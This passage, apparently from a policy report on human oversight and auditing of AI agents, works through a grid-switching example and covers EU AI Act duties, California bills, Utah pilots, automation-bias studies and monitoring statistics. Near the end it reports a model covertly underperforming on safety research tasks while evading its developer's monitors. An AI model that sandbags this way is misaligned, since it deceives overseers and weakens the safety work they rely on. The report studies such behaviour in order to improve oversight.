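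The stop button is also hard to build where the system has no safe state to stop in, as with a hospital's power supply. In such cases, pressing it has to transfer control to a backup controller or to engineers who are ready to take over.

Article 14(5) requires human confirmation for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under recital 73 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the two may belong to different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system.

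The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the rule may matter less in practice than it appears to.

The word "separately" is important in the rule because the second person's check may add little if they can see that the first person has already clicked "confirmed".

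### California's two attempts

California considered a general rule requiring human approval, which the EU did not adopt. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), the final version would have required a person to monitor certain AI systems in real time and approve "any plan or action" before execution. It covered AI that operates, manages, oversees or controls access to critical infrastructure in the 16 sectors that the federal government uses.

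The bill applied only to state agencies. Private companies and local public bodies distribute most of California's electricity, so the bill would usually not have covered a city network with a switching agent.

It also had a wide exception. If an agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. Nobody outside the agency had to agree. Because the test covered disruption but not how dangerous the system's actions were, an agency could have used the exception more easily for a fast, dangerous system than for a slow, harmless one.

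McNerney and the committees changed the bill several times:

- The version that the Senate passed by 37 votes to 0 in June 2025 named six sectors. It exempted an existing automated system only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised it.
- On 7 July 2025 McNerney added mandatory incident reports, due between four hours and 14 days after an organisation detected the incident.
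- On 17 July he removed the reports, widened the list of sectors and replaced the narrow exception with the "substantially disruptive" one.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the reporting rules might have conflicted with other bills. Industry opponents, led by the trade group TechNet, also seem to have objected mainly to these rules.

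Cost remained a problem. Legislative staff estimated that agencies might together spend tens of millions of dollars a year, and the state's emergency services office alone expected to need $4.6 million in the first year. In August 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds expensive bills to decide on them together. A year later, the committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) recorded the result as "Hold in committee". By then, the bill's deadline for setting up human oversight, 1 July 2026, had passed.

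McNerney's second bill, SB 1011, targeted the companies that SB 833 left out. CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026) summarises the February 2026 version, which covered private and public power and gas utilities. It would have required them to file a safety plan before using high-risk automated systems in live operation, run the systems in a staging mode first, and report within 24 hours if a system contributed to an outage affecting more than 500 customers.

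Later versions passed most of the work to the state's utilities regulator, which was to write standards by 2028. The April text still specified what a human reviewer needs. GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows the deleted passage, under which reviewers had to have:

- expertise in the area affected
- enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the output
- authority to reject, change or postpone it without suffering for it
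- a workflow free of targets and pressures that make rejection impractical

In May the Senate Appropriations Committee removed these criteria to give the regulator more flexibility and to lower costs. The regulator would have had to set its own requirements for high-risk and safety-sensitive uses, and utilities would have had to keep enough staff for meaningful review. Opponents still objected. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that the definition of an AI model would cover decades-old systems for managing outages and power plants.

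The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May. Both bills are dead because the legislature finished its work for the session on 1 September, as RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026) reports. A new session opens on 7 December 2026, and such a rule would need a new bill.

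The deleted criteria were probably the most useful part of either bill, because a rule that only requires human approval is easy to satisfy by having a tired person press a button.

### Choosing the actions that need a person

IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". To apply this, an operator has to assess each type of action for reversibility, severity, time and authority.

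An action should count as reversible only if the harm it causes can be undone. An engineer can reopen a breaker seconds after an agent wrongly closes it, but that won't help a worker who was touching the line. In many uses, few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined appeared irreversible, though it used its own model to classify them.

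Severity separates irreversible trifles from disasters. A message sent to the wrong contractor is irreversible too, but nobody needs to approve every message.

The time available limits what human approval can do. If a review takes two minutes and a fault will destroy a transformer in one second, the transformer will be lost before anyone can respond. Conventional relays already handle such faults without human approval. For events that develop over a few minutes, engineers can approve a plan in advance ("if this cable fails, do these four things") and let the agent carry it out.

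Both the agent and the person who confirms its actions have limited authority. The agent should have to ask before going beyond what someone has told it to do, even if the action looks harmless. The engineer on duty also lacks the authority to approve some actions, such as choosing which district loses power in a shortage.

For the switching agent, the result might look like this.

| Action | Can anyone undo the harm? | Time to decide | Oversight |
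| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energise a line after repairs | No, if someone is still on it | Hours | Prior approval, plus the interlock |
| Disconnect a district in a shortage | Not for people on powered medical equipment | Minutes to hours | Prior approval by the shift manager |
| Move load to reduce energy losses | Usually | Minutes | Supervision |
| Isolate a short circuit | The fault does the harm | Under a second | Automatic relay, with review afterwards |

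The gateway should do this sorting. If the agent labels its own actions and has wrongly identified a line as clear, it will also label the command as routine, and nobody will see it.

Actions that don't need prior approval may still need a look at intervals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a formula for how far apart those checks can be. If each action is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then a run of *L* actions is entirely correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. For this to stay above a target *τ*, the longest permissible run is

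*L* = ln *τ* ÷ ln *p*, rounded down.

With 0.7 unsafe actions among 500, *p* is 0.9986. If the operator wants a 95% chance that a run contains no unsafe action, *L* is 36, so an engineer would check the agent's work about 14 times a day. But 0.9986 is an average, and the formula requires a value that holds for every action. If *p* falls to 0.98 in an ice storm, the engineer has to check after every second action. Li and colleagues also advise checking before any irreversible action.

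### What the reviewer must see

Suppose an AI agent displays this request on an engineer's screen: "Close breaker 212 to restore supply to Mill Street. Line 7 is clear. Approve?" The engineer can check that the request makes sense but not whether line 7 is clear, because the only evidence on the screen comes from the agent.

Li and colleagues state that if two situations produce the same internal record, but the agent's action is right in one and wrong in the other, nobody who reads only that record can always tell them apart. Adding reviewers who read the same record doesn't help, because the missing fact has to come from outside that record.

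A useful approval screen would therefore show:

- the exact command, and which customers and crews it affects
- a reading from the line's own sensor and the crew supervisor's sign-off, both independent of the agent
- what happens if the engineer says no, and how long the decision can wait
- anything unusual, such as a network configuration the agent has never handled

The order in which a reviewer sees information also matters. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a sentencing system in which judges enter their own reasoning before they see the computer's risk score, so that the score can't anchor them. An engineer could likewise mark which lines have crews on them before seeing the agent's proposal. This takes longer, so it makes sense for the most serious actions but would be too slow for all 500.

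### Utah's shrinking review

Utah is testing a way to reduce review as evidence accumulates. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

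An earlier Utah pilot with the company Doctronic covers renewals of existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that they check a random sample of about 10%.

These numbers give modest assurance. If physicians find no errors in 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. That limit falls to about 1.2% after 250 prescriptions without errors and about 0.6% after 500. This assurance seems adequate for creams, where most mistakes mean irritated skin and a change of treatment, but it would be far too weak for energising power lines. The calculation assumes that the physicians notice every error. The count should restart after a major update to the model.

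A 10% sample finds common errors quickly but rare ones slowly. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescription renewals a week and gets five wrong. The sample will include a wrong renewal about once every two weeks, by which time the AI will have made about ten such errors. Each wrong renewal has a 90% chance of not being reviewed by a physician.

### How well people check

Experiments on automation bias have had fairly discouraging results, even with expert reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. They worked through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, and were randomly assigned to receive either sound suggestions or a set with deliberate errors in three of the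 cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the sound suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed set. Training therefore didn't eliminate automation bias, but the trial can't show whether training reduced it because there was no untrained group.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases.

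| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

People seem to accept more AI errors when disagreeing takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) tested 2,784 people on an annotation task with AI suggestions. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. This supports the criterion about workflows that make rejection impractical, which California's senators deleted from SB 1011. An engineer who can approve with one click but must write a report after every rejection will probably approve too often.

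People also miss things because they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for tools, as airport screeners search for weapons. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the running example, 0.14% of actions are unsafe (0.7 of 500). The automatic checker makes mistakes harder for the reviewer to spot, because it removes the obvious ones and leaves a few subtle ones among hundreds of good proposals. Planting test errors would make targets less rare and would also measure how well the reviewers are doing.

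The best evidence on approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests with little thought after approving many others, comes from programmers who use AI agents. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably fine. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each action to supervising the agent, which is sensible when most mistakes in code are easy to undo.

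A weakness of supervision is that attention fades when nothing happens. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021, whose pilots didn't notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle was malfunctioning and couldn't recover once the autopilot disengaged.

None of these experiments tested control-room engineers, but they suggest that an operator shouldn't assume a catch rate of 80% or more without measuring it. They also suggest that a rate of 30% is possible even for qualified people who are trying to do the job well.

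### When the reviewer is less accurate than the AI

Some critics go further and argue that human review can make results worse. Microsoft's October 2026 study, described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, gives them strong evidence. Its AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

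Suppose a physician reviews the AI's emergency diagnoses and insists on their own whenever the two disagree. The final answer is then always the physician's, and accuracy falls from 80% to 47%. A physician who overrides less often does less damage, but has to choose well. If the AI's and the physician's errors were independent, the cases would divide like this:

- both right: 0.80 × 0.47 = 37.6%
- only the AI right: 0.80 × 0.53 = 42.4%
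- only the physician right: 0.20 × 0.47 = 9.4%
- both wrong: 0.20 × 0.53 = 10.6%

Cases where only the AI is right are about 4.5 times as common as cases where only the physician is right. If the physician wrongly overrides the AI in 10% of the first group, they must correctly override it in at least 45% of the second for the final decisions to be as accurate as the AI's alone.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and lowered it when the AI alone was more accurate.

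One argument for human confirmation is that somebody has to be accountable. A patient or a line worker's family can hold a doctor or an engineer responsible, but it is less clear whom they can hold responsible for an AI. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether the company in the Doctronic pilot bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor would.

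The need for accountability justifies making someone responsible for an AI system's actions, but it is a poor reason to have a person approve every action. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's statements even though no employee had approved them, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for them. Requiring individual approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the family. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for such a person, who absorbs the blame for a task that people can't do reliably.

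A better reply is that real reviewers know things that a simulated case leaves out. In Microsoft's study, the AI could get relevant facts by asking for them. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is frightened of the relative who answers all the questions. A control engineer may have just taken a call from a crew that is running late. Such a reviewer could be worse than the AI at diagnosis or switching in general and still be right about this case. A reviewer who sits in another building and sees only the agent's screen loses this advantage.

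The third reply concerns independent errors, and its strength depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. A physician who rejects a diagnosis has to supply another, which may be worse, whereas an engineer who rejects a switching action can often leave the network as it is. Suppose an engineer catches only 30% of the 0.7 unsafe actions a day and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. That prevents an unsafe action about every five days but causes ten needless delays a day. If delays do little harm, even this mediocre reviewer is worth having. During a storm, when customers are waiting for power and each delay can hurt someone, the same reviewer may do more harm than good.

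The objection is strong where the human replaces the AI's judgement with their own, but weak where the human has a veto and waiting is safe. The diagnostic results are not evidence against all human confirmation, because they compare physicians' own diagnoses with the AI's and don't measure how well a physician checks a diagnosis the AI has made. However, a veto helps only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, and the experiments on automation bias show that seeing the AI's suggestion can easily remove that independence.

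### How many actions to review

If an engineer spends two minutes on each of the agent's 500 daily actions, review takes

500 × 2 = 1,000 minutes, or 16.7 hours a day.

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of 500 delegated actions, confirming them all takes 1,000 minutes, which is more than two full shifts. If 50 of those actions could do irreversible harm, reviewing only those takes 100 minutes.

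The number of unsafe actions that get through depends on the reviewer's attention. If 0.7 unsafe actions a day reach a reviewer who checks every action, catching 80% of them lets through 0.14 a day, or about one a week, while catching 30% lets through 0.49 a day, or about one every two days. A person who reviews for hours is more likely to catch close to 30%.

The table compares this with reviewing only the 50. It gives the number of unsafe actions the agent would carry out in a year, assuming that these are spread evenly, so that a tenth of them are irreversible.

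| Review | Hours a day | Unsafe irreversible actions a year | Unsafe reversible actions a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 26 | 230 |
| All 500, catching 80% | 16.7 | 5 | 46 |
| All 500, catching 30% | 16.7 | 18 | 161 |
| Only the 50, catching 80% | 1.7 | 5 | 230 |

If the shorter list keeps the reviewer attentive, it prevents as many irreversible unsafe actions as careful review of everything, in a tenth of the time. However, nobody stops the 230 reversible ones. That is 184 more a year than under careful full review, and many would be short outages for a few hundred customers. More unsafe actions get through in total than under careless review of everything, but fewer of them are irreversible.

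Actions are classed as "reversible" by their effect on ordinary customers, but a ten-minute outage can be fatal for someone at home on a ventilator with a flat battery. A series of reversible actions can also use up the network's spare capacity until one more fault blacks out a district, and an engineer who sees only a tenth of the actions is unlikely to notice. Engineers who rarely look at routine switching will gradually know less about the network, which makes them worse at reviewing the 50 actions they do see.

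If unsafe actions are spread evenly, they are as rare on the shorter list as on the full one. About 0.14% of the 50 are unsafe, so the reviewer will see one about every two weeks. The advantage of the shorter list is that it saves time. At ten minutes each, long enough to check a sensor and phone the crew, the 50 reviews would take 8.3 hours, half as long as a quick look at all 500. The operator could spend some of the time saved on the 14 daily checks of the agent's recent work, which would catch some overloads and bad patterns before they caused lasting damage.

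IMDA advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. If the engineer approves 50 actions in a row and spends four seconds on each, the operator has good reason to think that nobody phoned the crew before the approvals.

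## Continuous auditing during use

Nobody will notice an engineer's four-second approvals without reading the approval log. The agent, the checker and the interlock can also get worse during use, for example because the operator has rebuilt part of the network since the last tests.

The network operator's staff can monitor the agent every day, but they are assessing their own work. An independent auditor has less reason to judge the agent favourably, but one who visits twice a year will probably miss a fault that lasts a week. An authority can order the agent out of service, but it usually hears of a problem only after something has gone wrong. Each of the three therefore needs evidence from the others.

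### The evidence that the AI Act requires

The first piece of evidence is the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows before release that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 43 involves an outside body for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws require one. All other uses in Annex III, including electricity supply, need only "internal control", so the switching agent's provider does the assessment alone. An outside body's certificate for an Annex III system expires after four years at most, but the agent's provider has no certificate and needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification. The Commission could later extend outside assessment to uses such as electricity supply.

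Once the agent is running, most of the evidence comes from its logs. Article 12, which the 2026 amendment did not change, requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum contents for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, but it has no such list for electricity networks. A useful record of one switching action would contain the readings the agent received, its proposal, the checker's verdict, who approved it and how many seconds they took, the command, and the breaker's position afterwards. It would also include the model version, so that people can tell whether a rise in errors followed an update.

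Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months of the agent's logs cover about 91,000 proposals, about 455 of them unsafe, which is enough to study common mistakes. But a proposal that would energise a line with a crew on it occurs only about once every five years. The operator would do well to keep logs for years, because six months of them have a 90% chance of containing no such proposal.

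Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies. Much of that data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. Under the original Act, a binding template for the monitoring plan was due by February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. The high-risk requirements start to apply to the agent three months after that deadline.

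Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It must report at the latest:

- 2 days after learning of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a widespread infringement
- 10 days after learning of a death
- 15 days after learning of other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment

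The first report may be incomplete. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. The 2026 amendment kept these deadlines but sends some providers' reports to the Commission's AI Office rather than to national authorities. Reports about the agent would still go to the national authority because critical infrastructure is an exception.

A three-hour blackout may not count as "irreversible", so the two-day deadline might not apply. Article 73 also doesn't cover near misses. If the interlock blocks a command that would have killed a crew, the provider doesn't have to report it, although few events would give an authority more information about the agent. The European Commission drafted guidance with definitions and examples and took comments on it until November 2025, but it doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December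 2026.

It is also unclear whether these duties already apply. The legislators postponed the high-risk requirements but not the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert treats both articles as applicable since then to AI in regulated products. But the legislators also postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, so a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk until that article applies and that there is nothing to monitor or report. This argument looks fairly strong, though a provider whose system had contributed to a death would be unwise to rely on it.

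National authorities can demand the documentation and training data, and the source code if tests and documents haven't settled whether a system complies. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system fails the evaluation, the authority gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. The Act doesn't schedule routine inspections for a system like the agent, although sector regulators may have their own powers to inspect. Before an accident, the law therefore relies mostly on the checks that the provider and the operator choose to make.

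### What to check, how often and when to act

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, is one of the more detailed proposals for filling this gap. Its central idea is that evidence expires. Each test result applies only to the model, tools, permissions and data that produced it, and someone must review it by a set date.

How much a change affects a test result depends on the size of the change and how heavily the result depends on the part that changed. Suppose the provider replaces the agent's language model, which is a major change. The measured error rate of 0.5% depends critically on the model, so it becomes invalid. A test of how well engineers spot the agent's mistakes depends less on the model, but the operator must still repeat it. Tests of the interlock don't depend on the model, so they remain valid. Checking dependencies this way takes much less work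 than repeating every test, but it only works if somebody has listed the dependencies correctly.

How often to check a system depends on the possible harm, how many people it could reach, how well the safeguards have performed in tests, how old the evidence is, and whether anyone could detect a failure before it does harm. Srivastava turns these judgements into four monitoring tiers, with the following default intervals.

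| Monitoring tier | Automated check | Review by a person | Retest of safeguards | Longest authorisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

The agent belongs in tier 1 even if its interlock has an excellent record, because a line goes live instantly and detection will always be slower than the harm. When the harm is severe, this alone is enough for tier 1. The agent's authorisation would lapse unless somebody decided at least every 90 days that it may continue.

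Applied to the agent, the checks might look like this.

| What to check | How | Finding | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Compare readings with a second sensor; count network layouts that were absent from testing | Many unfamiliar layouts | Restrict the agent to familiar ones |
| Outputs | Have an engineer judge a random sample of proposals | The unsafe rate has risen | Retest before any wider use |
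| Actions | Match every command with an approval and a breaker position | A command without its required approval | Stop and investigate |
| Safeguards | Send forbidden commands to a test copy of the gateway | One gets through | Stop, unless another proven barrier remains |
| Reviewers | Plant unsafe proposals among the real ones | Engineers miss too many | Limit the agent to actions that need no approval |

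Several of these responses follow R-BED's defaults. If the gravest kind of harm occurs, the system must stop until a review is finished. Repeated near misses require a repair and an independent retest, which is stricter than Article 73. If the evidence for an important claim expires, the system may run only under restrictions, and only if a proven safeguard still blocks the danger. A lack of alarms from something nobody monitors counts as missing evidence rather than a good sign.

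### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

Under R-BED, a human reviewer counts as a safeguard only if the operator has tested the reviewer's performance. The operator must plant known errors among real proposals, at a realistic workload, and measure how many the reviewer catches. It must also measure how many good proposals the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who blocks everything isn't useful either. For the gravest risks, a team's measurements of its own performance don't count. A reviewer who lacks the power to block or reverse an action fails automatically.

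Suppose the operator requires engineers to catch at least 80% of unsafe proposals and plants 30 to test them. If the engineers catch 27, or 90%, the sample is so small that the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above 76%, so under R-BED the question of whether they meet the requirement stays unresolved. Catching 28 would have been enough. At two planted proposals a week, the test takes 15 weeks, longer than a 90-day authorisation, so the operator would have to plant them somewhat faster.

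The gateway must recognise and block planted errors, or an engineer who misses one could cause the kind of accident that human confirmation is meant to prevent. Engineers may also learn what planted errors look like. Even so, planting errors seems the best available way to measure whether human confirmation works.

### What testing R-BED itself has had

So far nobody has tested whether R-BED makes systems safer. Srivastava demonstrates it on an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. The control blocks all 25 forced attempts to get an oversized refund, but its failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%. This is above the preset limit of 10%, so the control doesn't pass. After a repair, it blocks 60 more attempts, which lowers the highest possible failure rate to 6.0%, and it passes. A script reproduces the arithmetic, but all the counts are made up.

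Srivastava acknowledges this and lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that trained reviewers would agree on the status of the same evidence more often than by chance and that teams could keep the records at an acceptable cost. The intervals in the table are illustrative defaults and don't come from data. R-BED also has no rule for small changes that add up, so an agent whose provider patches it every week could change a lot without invalidating much of the evidence. It is best treated as a careful checklist, though its requirement to measure human reviewers has good support from the experiments on automation bias.

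### How long a decline can stay hidden

Suppose the agent's rate of unsafe proposals doubles from 0.5% to 1%. An auditor who judges a random sample needs to choose two error rates for the test. With a one-sided 5% test, an unchanged agent sets off a false alarm 5% of the time. With 80% power, the test detects a true doubling 80% of the time. The sample size is then

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.005 × 0.995) + 0.842 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)]² ≈ 1,600.

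In 1,600 proposals, an unchanged agent makes about 8 unsafe ones and the worse agent about 16. The auditor raises the alarm at 13. (Counts are whole numbers, so the false alarm rate is actually about 6%.)

If the auditor checks 50 of the 500 proposals made each day, the test takes 32 days. If the auditor checks all 500, it takes just over three days. Over 32 days, the worse agent makes about 160 unsafe proposals instead of 80.

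The sample has to be random and can't just be the 50 irreversible actions that an engineer confirms each day, because the agent might handle those well and get worse at everything else. The auditor also has to recognise unsafe proposals. An auditor who notices only half of them would need to review about 3,200 proposals, which would take 64 days at 50 a day.

The operator needs to count unsafe actions both among those the agent proposes and among those the checker lets through. Auditing the proposals is quicker, because unsafe actions are rarer once the checker has removed most of them. Only 0.14% of the actions it lets through are unsafe, and detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 5,700 actions. But a fault in the checker shows up only in the actions it lets through.

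Most operators would not want to wait for a full sample before looking at the results. Yet looking repeatedly creates false alarms. Someone who runs a fresh 5% test on each day's data for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each unsafe proposal adds 0.693, the natural logarithm of 0.01 ÷ 0.005.
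3. Each safe proposal subtracts 0.005, from the logarithm of 0.99 ÷ 0.995.
4. The score never goes below zero, so a long good spell can't hide a later decline.
5. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, the alarm sounds.

Each unsafe proposal raises the score by as much as about 138 safe ones lower it. At a rate of 0.5%, unsafe proposals come about 200 apart on average, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 1% they come about 100 apart, and the score climbs. An operator who sets a higher threshold gets fewer false alarms but slower detection. The figures below are approximate and assume that somebody checks all 500 proposals a day. If they check only 50, every interval is ten times as long.

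| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in noticing a doubled rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27 days | 2.3 days |
| 4 | 82 days | 3.3 days |
| 5 | 234 days | 4.4 days |
| 6 | 1.8 years | 5.4 days |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 adds only about two days of delay but makes false alarms more than eight times rarer. The operator could also use both thresholds, having an engineer investigate at 3 and removing some of the agent's permissions at 5. The score rises faster when the decline is larger. If the unsafe rate jumped to 5% during an ice storm, for example, the score would pass 5 in about nine hours.

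Sampling does not work for proposals to energise an occupied line, because they are too rare for any sample to reveal a change in time. The auditor has to test the interlock directly and count near misses instead.

### Independence, access and the right to publish

An auditor's figures are worth little if the auditor depends on the company's goodwill. Srivastava distinguishes four degrees of independence: the team that runs the system, another team under the same management, an internal department that reports directly to top management, and an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. Greater independence doesn't make the evidence correct, because an outsider who sees only what the company selects may know less than the team that runs the system.

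In 2026, two AI developers tried arrangements that address both problems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

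METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) suggests that access and publication both matter. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

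METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor who saw only the public version would presumably have judged it more favorably. If Anthropic had been able to veto the review, readers might have learned only that METR agreed with the conclusion.

Auditors shouldn't rely on a company's monitors alone, because monitors can miss covert underperformance. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Staff had noticed the model abandoning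 working solutions, and comparing matched tasks made the gap measurable.

When work is merely poor, a monitor has no single forbidden act to flag. An auditor would need about 390 independent items of each type to detect a drop from 16% to 10%, by the same kind of calculation as above. A comparable test for the switching agent would present the same network problem in two districts, or on a weekday and a weekend, and compare the quality of the proposals.

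According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties for developers rest on self-declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Those duties concern general-purpose models, but the criticism also applies to the agent, because its provider assesses itself.

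METR has to judge what a model might do in almost any setting, so it needs access to the model, its training and the company's internal monitoring. The auditor of a utility's switching agent has to judge only one configuration in one network. That auditor can do without the model's weights but needs access to the logs, the gateway and the staff rota, and a way to test the interlock. The auditor can also compare the operator's claims with outage and accident records. In a hospital, such records come more slowly because a missed diagnosis may surface only months later.

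The developers' arrangements would be hard to copy across thousands of hospitals, since there aren't enough specialists to put six in each. The arrangements are also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the results might not renew them. A utility has better reasons for secrecy than most, because a published weakness in its gateway would help attackers. A sensible compromise is for the auditor to send the full report to the authority and publish the conclusions, along with any disagreement with the operator.

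### Objections, and what existing audits have achieved

The cost is moderate for a network operator. Judging 50 random proposals a day at two minutes each takes about 600 hours a year, or €36,500 at €60 an hour. Judging all 500 would cost ten times as much. If direct switching saves the operator €2 million a year, as in the earlier example, it can afford even the full check. The objection is much stronger for a small clinic with one diagnostic tool, because the clinic may see too few cases to detect a decline. The provider could pool results from many clinics, and Article 72 gives it a reason to do so.

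Privacy is harder to reconcile with auditing because the most useful logs contain information about people. A record of who approved each action and how quickly also shows how employees perform, and hospital logs contain patients' diagnoses. The operator could keep the technical record for years but replace names with codes after a few months, and let auditors read sensitive logs only on its premises. It could also report the results of planted errors by team rather than by individual, because engineers who expect to lose their jobs for missing a planted error will put their effort into spotting the tests.

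Auditor capture occurs when auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit regardless of the true level. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved some factories to a new system. Auditors in the new system were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

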